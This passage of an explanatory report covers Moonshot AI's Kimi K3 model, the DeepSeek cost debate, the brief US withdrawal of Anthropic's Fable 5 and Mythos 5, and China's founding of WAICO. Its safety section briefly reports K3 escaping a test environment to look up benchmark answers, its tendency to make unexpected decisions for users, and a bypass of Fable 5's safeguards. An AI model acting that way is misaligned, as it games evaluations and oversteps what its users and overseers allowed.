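# Kimi K3 and China's bid to set AI rules at the 2026 World AI Conference

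## Open-weight models, the DeepSeek shock and China's earlier proposals for AI rules

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a large language model, on 16 July 2026 and promised that anyone would be able to download it. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to found this organization (WAICO) the same day. On 17 July, China's president, Xi Jinping, presented WAICO in a speech to the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every year. Many observers considered the model and the speech together and asked whether China now had the technology to back its claim to help write the world's rules for AI.

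### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which it uses to do simple arithmetic on text. Its developer feeds it trillions of words and keeps adjusting the weights until it predicts well what comes next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a large enough computer, or train it further to change the information it can provide, how it writes and what it refuses to do.

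An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A closed model's weights stay on machines that the developer or a partner controls, and customers use the model over the internet. "Open source" ought to mean more than open weights. Anyone may read, change and pass on the code of open-source software, and the nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code, which companies usually keep private. The Chinese firm DeepSeek, for instance, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which *LLMs4All* (2025) notes gives researchers unrestricted access to the weights. But DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Chinese officials and most newspapers still say "open source", so in quotations the phrase usually means open weights.

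Unlike the developer of a closed model, who can quickly switch it off for everyone, the developer of an open-weight model can't disable copies that other people have downloaded. It can take down its own copy, close its service and withhold the next version, but people can keep running their copies without permission. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, points out that downloading a model also gets around government control. Governments still have some influence over users. For example, they can refuse to do business with companies that run a given model.

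The same fact worries people concerned about misuse. The American lab Anthropic keeps the data of customers of its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that its staff can spot attacks and stop them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A developer that has released a model's weights cannot do this for copies running elsewhere, or fix a faulty safeguard in them.

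Most users of large open-weight models rent access to them from companies with the right hardware rather than downloading them. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, has 671 billion parameters (the learned numbers). At one byte each, they fill about 671 gigabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Because the weights are open, many companies can serve the same model, so users have a choice of suppliers and no single company can take the model away.

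### DeepSeek's R1 and the $6 million figure

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Its developers trained it to do this mainly by trial and error, rewarding correct answers in mathematics and coding rather than teaching it to imitate examples that people had selected. *LLMs4All* rates R1 as comparable to o1, then the reasoning model of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. R1 was free for anyone to download, and a claim spread that it had cost about $6 million to make.

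On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17%. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called it the biggest one-day loss of value for a US company. The Edge Singapore put the loss at $589 billion, more than double the previous record of about $279 billion, set by Nvidia in September 2024. The S&P 500 index lost 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 nearly 3%. Investors feared that if a small Chinese firm could nearly match the best American models with so few chips, the world would need fewer chips than they had assumed. People have since used "DeepSeek moment" for any Chinese release that shocks markets and policymakers.

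The cost figure needs careful reading because versions of it have reappeared with nearly every Chinese model since. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour to get $5.576 million. Pre-training, the long first phase of training on text, took 2.664 million of those hours. The report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on design and data.

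So the figure covered one successful training run of V3, and the cost of training R1 was additional. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later paper from the company, lists 512 H800 chips running for about 198 hours on a trial version and about 80 hours on R1 itself, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. That makes roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rental rate, the figure DeepSeek published in September 2025. Scientific American said in a subtitle that the firm had made R1 "for $300,000", though the article adds the roughly $6 million for the base model.

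Some people doubted DeepSeek's count of chip-hours at the time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a way to check it, using long-established formulas that estimate roughly how much computation a model of a given size needs for a given quantity of text. The formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. The reported figure is therefore plausible, though this does not prove that the company told the truth.

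DeepSeek still saved a lot of computing time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, eleven times as many hours as DeepSeek used for V3.

Newspapers compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total, including on buildings, salaries and failed experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that comparison, DeepSeek had spent several times less, not hundreds of times less. Amodei sold a rival product and argued in the same essay for limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. Even so, training costs should be compared with training costs, not with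 a company's total spending. Data Center Dynamics added that DeepSeek had not rented its servers and that this was not its only training run.

A single figure can leave out a great deal, as *Olmo 3* (2025) shows. The paper covers another family of models, whose developers preferred to report how long training took. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training (the shorter phase after pre-training), they ran four candidates for 36 hours, each on 256 chips, which used about 37,000 chip-hours in total. DeepSeek's published total for all of V3's post-training is 5,000 chip-hours.

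Cheaper training did not reduce demand for chips as investors had feared, at least over these eighteen months. By 2026 the leading labs were short of computing power. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes Anthropic tightening limits on paying users in March because it lacked capacity, and agreeing by May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent machines from a direct competitor.

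DeepSeek's success also gave evidence to both sides of the argument over export controls. The United States had barred sales of the H800 to China in 2023, but DeepSeek had used that chip to come close to the most capable models of the day. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that hardware controls cannot fully stop a country from reaching that level. Amodei thought R1 made the controls more important. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that money was never the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were, which suggests that the controls did hold the company back.

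OpenAI's researchers suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, usually draws on a stronger model and can save a great deal of time and money. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal *Nature*'s referees for the R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that its base model had been trained on text from the open web, some of it written by AI. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be certain, but thought DeepSeek had probably not needed to copy, because other labs had repeated its method successfully. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in June 2026 that distillation was "almost certainly" how Chinese labs such as DeepSeek had closed much of the gap. These views conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek denied one kind of copying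 for one model, while the Council was describing Chinese labs over several years.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, suggests that DeepSeek had not kept up with American AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest leads in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use. As an American agency, CAISI has a stake in the outcome. The results are also little evidence on whether DeepSeek had caught up in January 2025, when R1 came out, because the American models included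 GPT-5, which did not exist then.

CAISI's later test of DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, is more informative. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, NIST reports 74% for V4 Pro and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model can do well on a public test partly because its developers had seen that test or similar questions, so a narrow gap on public benchmarks is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

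People used the models anyway. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, more than any other open-weight model there, according to Scientific American. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

### Moonshot AI before K3

Moonshot is also a start-up. Its co-founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin, received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2019. O'Brien (2026), in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan*, reports that former colleagues there remember Yang for fundamental work in machine learning and for a love of rock bands. Moonshot's backers include the technology groups Alibaba and Tencent. Its chatbot, Kimi, was among the most popular in China in 2024 but fell in the rankings after DeepSeek released R1. In July 2025 Moonshot followed DeepSeek in releasing the weights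 of a new model, Kimi K2.

A reasoning version, K2 Thinking, followed in November 2025, when investors valued Moonshot at $3.3 billion. Moonshot reported that it scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from many subjects, against 41.7% for GPT-5. It also beat American models on two tests of finding information on the web. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, asked whether this was another DeepSeek moment, and whether to expect one every couple of months. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* calculated that access to the model cost between a sixth and a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged.

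CNBC reported a training cost of $4.6 million, which Moonshot would not comment on. Judging by V3, that figure probably covers the final training run at most. Zhang Ruiwang, a Beijing systems architect quoted in The Star, said prices were low because Chinese models still trailed the best American ones overall, so their makers had to compete on cost.

Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had based one of its main products on Moonshot's K2.5. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling its Claude models. Beijing calls such accusations groundless.

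### What China had proposed, from 2017 to 2025

China's interest in AI rules predates all of these models. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It was chiefly an industrial plan that aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also instructed officials to prepare laws and ethical norms for AI at home and to take part in governing it abroad, but these instructions were binding only on Chinese officials.

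Xi addressed other governments directly in October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, a larger voice for developing countries, and talks within the United Nations about an international body for AI. It also objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back the AI of others, clearly referring to the United States, which tightened its chip controls that same month. The initiative was a statement of China's position, and no other state signed it or took on a duty under it.

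In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, with American support, a resolution that China had drafted on AI "capacity-building", which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power that AI requires. The resolution is not binding, but with it China won the whole membership's formal backing for the part of its programme from which developing countries had most to gain.

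Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC on 26 July 2025, days after President Trump published a plan to secure American dominance in AI by cutting regulation. Li said that without openness AI would end up in the hands of a few countries and companies, and promised to share Chinese advances, especially with developing countries, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). He called the shortage of chips and computing power a bottleneck. He also wanted a global framework of rules that most countries could accept, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. Bloomberg Law's *China Vies to Unseat US in Fight for $4.8 Trillion AI Market* (2025) reports that the foreign officials at the conference came mostly from developing countries.

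That conference had two separate results. The first was a plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes it as building on Xi's 2023 initiative. Its 13 points range from data centres and clean power to open-source communities, shared data and technical standards. On safety, China called for risk assessments, a testing system and tiered management based on risk. It wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance, and it backed a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, both of which the UN was then preparing. Almost every sentence in the plan begins with some form of "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage". The plan sets no deadlines or penalties and does not require governments to report on what they have done.

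The other was the proposal for a world AI cooperation organization, which the Action Plan does not mention. Global Times (2025) reported that Beijing was tentatively considering Shanghai as the headquarters. The state news agency Xinhua promised "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", but the Taipei Times noted that it did not explain how the body would be set up or work. After the conference, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, saw at least three camps: the United States and its allies, China with perhaps many countries of the Global South (the developing countries that China addresses in its AI diplomacy), and the European Union, which prefers to legislate.

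Xi raised the idea in person on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, after Trump had flown home. It was his first public statement on the organization, according to Firstpost's *At APEC summit, Xi calls for global AI regulator* (2025). Xi called AI a "public good for the international community". The name he used for the organization refers to cooperation; "regulator" is Firstpost's word. His proposal placed no obligations on anyone at the summit. Washington had resisted attempts to regulate AI through international bodies and preferred to leave it to domestic and private arrangements.

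Over eight years, China made many proposals for AI rules, none of which bound any other country. Non-binding agreements are common in AI governance. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a non-binding call for closer coordination, which the United States and Britain still refused to sign. China's proposals did become more consistent, and from 2023 onwards they all called for a UN role, help for developing countries and no exclusive clubs. The two UN bodies that China backed in 2025 were also created, though by the UN's members as a whole. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, records that the panel has 40 experts and that the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

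Yao et al. also show how open-weight models became part of China's diplomacy, counting their supply among the "public goods" that China offers the world, alongside training and infrastructure. One of their examples is Malaysia, where a local company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. A Chinese university report is bound to present this favourably, but the offer is real, because a government that has the weights can run the model in its own data centre under its own laws.

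### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States government strengthened that argument more than any Chinese speech had. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5. The company had announced the Mythos models in April but thought them too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software. It had let selected institutions in about 15 countries use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to keep users from using those abilities.

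At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, by which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees and foreign nationals living in the United States. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, Americans included, and did so that night.

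Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter. Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic. Officials had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, that it had found only minor, already known weaknesses, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was not under the same control, could do the same. Some observers thought the government was acting on a grudge. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) notes that in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had little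 right to complain about the government treating its product as dangerous, since the company had advertised it that way.

The motive for the order mattered less abroad than the proof that access could be cut off. European politicians had talked for some time of an American "kill switch" for technology, and now they had seen it used. Nolan (2026) collected reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access without warning. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, said that everyone had known of the dependence but had "never really felt" it. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, the French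 AI and Digital Council warned that cutting foreigners off from a service was becoming normal practice.

The practical damage was smaller than feared. AI Frontiers pointed out that GPT-5.5 remained on sale, that open-weight alternatives were only months behind, and that European administrations had not yet built much on American models. It also predicted that Washington would soon relent.

Chinese companies quickly saw an opportunity. Zhipu, the Beijing lab also known as Z.ai, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Zhipu's shares rose more than 30% in a day. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected companies and governments to consider models from outside the United States, including capable Chinese ones, until Washington made its criteria clear. Developers who had built products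 on Fable 5 told The Information that they felt let down when it became unavailable.

Chinese models were cheap enough to be popular without the order, though. A million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. In the week before Gordon wrote, Chinese companies already held the top four places on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models. By mid-July Chinese open-weight models held the top five, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

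The controls lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which is unlikely to have reassured people in Paris. In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed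 or Anthropic fell short. By then OpenAI, at the government's request, was letting only vetted partners use its newest model, GPT-5.6.

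## Kimi K3: how it is built, what it costs and how it was released

On 16 July 2026, people could use Kimi K3 only through Moonshot's chat website and apps, its coding tool Kimi Code, and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model for a per-token fee. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights by 27 July, so K3 was in practice a closed model for eleven days. Moonshot said it was using the time to settle technical details with the companies that would host K3 and with the maintainers of the free software that runs such models.

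Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, so the company stopped taking new subscriptions, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Users could not switch to another host because no one else offered K3 yet.

Moonshot released K3's weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, with a 47-page technical report also titled *Kimi K3* (2026). It followed the same sequence with K3.1 Pro, selling access from 23 October and releasing the weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as K3 with much more post-training.

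Moonshot designed K3 mainly for long jobs with little supervision. In one demonstration, K3 spent 48 hours working alone to design a small chip, which then ran correctly in simulation. The company conceded in the launch post that K3 was less capable overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which led public rankings at the time.

### 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion at a time

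K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest Chinese models before it, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0 from the delivery company Meituan, had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot's own K2 had about 1 trillion. Moonshot built K3 as a "mixture of experts", as DeepSeek had done with V3, because using all of its parameters for every token would be far too slow and expensive.

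A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and K3 has 93. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other tokens in the text. The second processes each token separately and contains most of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, this second part consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so any division of labour among them develops during training.

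All but one of K3's layers have 896 experts each, and the router selects 16 of them, or about 1.8%, for each token. Moonshot AI's model card lists 104 billion parameters in use per token, or 3.7% of the total. The share is higher than 1.8% because some parts of the model run for every token, chiefly attention and two "shared" experts in each layer. The dimensions on the card work out to about 2.72 trillion parameters for all the selectable experts and 49 billion for the selected ones, which leaves 55 billion for the parts that always run.

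This design saves computation but not memory. The next token may need a different set of experts, so a computer running K3 has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory.

The experts sit on many different chips, so K3 has to send data between chips in every layer. Moonshot reduced this traffic with a design called LatentMoE. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* traces the design to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. K3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, it compresses these to 3,584 before sending the token to the selected experts, then expands their combined result. This halves both the data sent and the size of each expert. Moonshot calls its version "Stable LatentMoE" because it added ways to stop numbers from growing too large during training, such as capping the values inside each expert at 100.

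Routers also tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. The chips holding those experts then fall behind, while the experts that receive few tokens learn little. Developers often correct this with a penalty or with small adjustments whose size they choose by hand. If K3's router divided the work evenly, each expert would receive one token in 56 (16 out of 896). Moonshot's method, Quantile Balancing, uses the router's scores for a large batch of tokens to calculate how much to raise or lower each expert's scores so that it receives about that share.

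### How K3 handles a million tokens

K3 can work with 1,048,576 tokens at once, eight times K2's limit. That is enough for a large codebase or several long books. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text eight times as long requires about 64 times as many comparisons. The model also stores a record of every earlier token, so it needs more memory as the text grows.

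In 69 of its 93 layers K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the main change, which is that KDA replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size, 128 rows by 128 columns. Each layer has 96 such tables, one for each of its attention "heads", which work in parallel. For every new token, the layer updates each table by this rule:

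$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ is the old table and $S_t$ the new one. The vector $v_t$ holds the new information, and $k_t$ is the label it is stored under. The layer first multiplies each row of the old table by a number between 0 and 1, taken from $\alpha_t$, so that the old contents fade. It then removes part of the entry already stored under $k_t$ and adds the new information there. The number $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, scales both the removal and the addition. "Delta" refers to the difference between the old entry and the new one. Updating the table takes as much computation for the millionth token as for the tenth.

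A table of fixed size cannot preserve every detail of a million tokens, so Moonshot kept full attention in the other 24 layers (every fourth one, plus the last). In those layers, K3 can look up a compressed record of any earlier token. Only about a quarter of the layers therefore need memory that grows with the text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) checked this layout against the configuration file that Moonshot released, and found almost the same proportion in Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters, one fifty-eighth as many as K3.

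Long texts still required a lot of computation in those 24 layers. Raschka notes that Moonshot changed the layers in K3.1 Pro so that each token uses at most 2,048 earlier positions, which the model selects.

### Attention Residuals and the 2.5-fold gain

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. The ninetieth layer cannot retrieve the third layer's output separately, because it is one small term in a long sum. Attention Residuals replace this sum with a weighted one. Each layer uses a learned vector to score the earlier outputs and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

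Storing all the earlier outputs for every token would take a lot of memory. As Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains, Moonshot grouped the layers into eight blocks of about 12, added up the outputs within each block, and applied the weights to the blocks. The benefit is small but consistent, and Raschka, citing the technical report, says the method adds about 4% to computation in training and 2% in use.

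Moonshot claims that these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. The figure comes from curves that plot how well a model predicts text against the computation used in pre-training. A 2.5-fold gain would mean that K3's recipe needs about 40% of the computation K2's needs to predict text equally well.

Each token of training text took about three times as much computation for K3 as for K2, because computation per token rises roughly with the number of active parameters, and K3 has 3.2 times as many. The figure therefore doesn't mean that K3 was cheaper to train than K2. It also doesn't show how much another lab would gain by copying the published design, because some of the improvement came from Moonshot's data.

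### Why one ordinary AI server is too small

The files take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits for each of the 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers commonly store parameters at 16 bits each, which would have made the download about 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot stored the experts in the MXFP4 format, which uses four bits per number plus an eight-bit scale shared by 32 numbers, or 4.25 bits on average. At that size, the experts' 2.72 trillion parameters take up about 1.45 terabytes, and the rest of the model, at 16 bits per parameter, would account for the other 0.11. During post-training, Moonshot trained K3 to work with this coarser rounding so that the compression would degrade the model less.

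A typical AI server has eight chips. If each has 192 gigabytes of memory, the server holds 1,536 gigabytes, which is 24 gigabytes less than Kimi K3's weights need. The server would also need room for the text that users are working on. DeepSeek-V3, which is less than half the size of K3, would fit easily.

Newer hardware has enough memory for the weights. The copy of Moonshot AI's model card on Dell's website lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Eight of these chips, at 288 gigabytes each, hold about 2.3 terabytes. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with very fast connections between them. K3 can run on fewer, but spreading its experts over many chips lets an operator serve more users at once and lowers the cost of each token.

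### What a job costs

Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A job with 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens therefore cost $0.60 plus $0.75, or $1.35. Programs that work in many steps often resend the same text, and the input price fell to $0.30 per million tokens for text that K3 had recently processed. Moonshot reported that this lower price applied to more than 90% of input in coding work. At exactly 90%, the same job would cost about $0.86.

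Fable 5 charges $50 per million tokens of output, so the output alone would cost $2.50. K3 was not cheap for a Chinese model, though. Its output cost more than four times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

List prices can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Customers pay for a model's reasoning as output, even if the final answer is one line. K3's output would cost as much as Fable 5's if K3 used about 3.3 times as many tokens, such as 167,000 where Fable 5 used 50,000. At launch, K3 always reasoned at maximum effort, the most expensive setting. Moonshot later added cheaper settings.

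Moonshot's own measurements suggest that Kimi K3 was still cheaper on at least one kind of task. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, the *Kimi K3* technical report puts the cost at $2.03 per question, about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar accuracy. Users would have to measure the savings on other kinds of work themselves.

By October the difference in list prices had narrowed. Moonshot charged $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) found that this was the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro was therefore cheaper to use than GPT-6.1 Sol only if it used fewer tokens.

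### The licence

Moonshot had released K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition. A company that used K2 in a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in that product. The company did not have to pay Moonshot or get its permission.

K3 has its own licence. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Willison (2026) quotes the clauses in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3, and the requirement covers "any commercial purpose", so a large cloud company would need an agreement even to use K3 in its own paid products.

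The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot seems to have set it low deliberately. In August it was reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting K3. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reports that they had not reached a deal. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International said in July that it had already agreed to share revenue, according to Outlook Business.

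Competition between hosts usually makes an open-weight model cheaper, but when K3's weights came out, Willison found seven companies selling it through OpenRouter, most of them at exactly Moonshot's prices. K3's terms may explain this, since a host that has to give Moonshot a share of its revenue has less room to undercut it.

Moonshot was more generous with its tools. *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, counts six software projects that Moonshot released alongside the model under the permissive MIT or Apache licences, including the code for KDA and the system used to train K3 on practical tasks. Other developers can build on these without using K3.

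### What "free to download" means for a ministry

A health ministry in a poorer country could use K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot, because it doesn't sell access to models and so the clause on hosting businesses wouldn't apply. Downloading the files would take about a day and a half over a 100-megabit connection, and nobody could take them back afterwards.

Running the model is the expensive part. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, 64 rented chips would cost $3,072 a day. That would pay for about 2,275 of the $1.35 jobs from Moonshot. Chips with more memory would probably cost more, and the ministry would also need engineers to run the system. Buying tokens from a host would be cheaper unless the ministry had thousands of such jobs every day, though it might still run the model itself if it had records it could not send abroad. Outlook Business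 reports that, because of the cost, analysts expected few users to run K3 on their own machines.

A ministry that buys tokens pays for K3 much as it would for a closed model, and the host sees its data, but the ministry can still switch hosts. A local host would often be the best choice, but a national telecoms company that sells model access will usually have more than $20 million in yearly revenue and so need Moonshot's agreement. A smaller local firm could sell access to K3 without that agreement, if it could get the chips. DeepSeek's R1, released under the plain MIT licence, required no such agreement.

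### What Moonshot published about safety

Moonshot AI's launch post lists three limitations. K3's answers can become unstable if the software around it fails to send back its earlier reasoning, and people found it less satisfactory to use than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The third, "excessive proactiveness", is closer to a safety warning. Moonshot had trained K3 to persist with long, difficult tasks, and when instructions were unclear it might "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". The company advised customers to write stricter limits into their instructions. In August, K3 got out of a test environment and looked up the answers to a benchmark online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

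In the launch post and model card, Moonshot did not include a section on misuse, explain what K3 should refuse to do, or report any tests of whether it would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Moonshot does count refusals by American models in the model card, on an in-house coding test that includes some cybersecurity tasks. It notes that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks, which helps to explain that model's lower score, but gives no count for K3.

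Moonshot tested K3's hacking ability and found that it was better at discovering flaws than exploiting them. According to the *Kimi K3* technical report, K3 identified 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software but failed 75% of the tasks that required it to take control of an operating system through its kernel, or core. These results are useful, but they don't show whether K3 will use that ability for anyone who asks. Moonshot also published them on the day it released the weights, so outsiders could not examine the tests and object before the release.

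On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their tests of K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack computer networks. K3 was much worse at this than the best American models. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. But in one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers ran only a few tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results cannot be used to compare the models' safeguards.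 Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as planned.

Moonshot took more care with K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release to avoid extending what freely available models could do. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

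## The Shanghai conference: a new organization and Xi Jinping's speech

WAIC, held from 17 to 20 July 2026, is partly a trade fair and partly a diplomatic meeting. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, recalls in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, that the two took place in buildings on opposite sides of a street. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, and 432 foreign speakers. Few large American technology companies took part, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi opened the conference in person for the first time, a day after governments signed WAICO's founding agreement.

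### Who founded WAICO

Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed for China, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th. By this list, no European Union member signed, nor did Britain, the United States or Canada.

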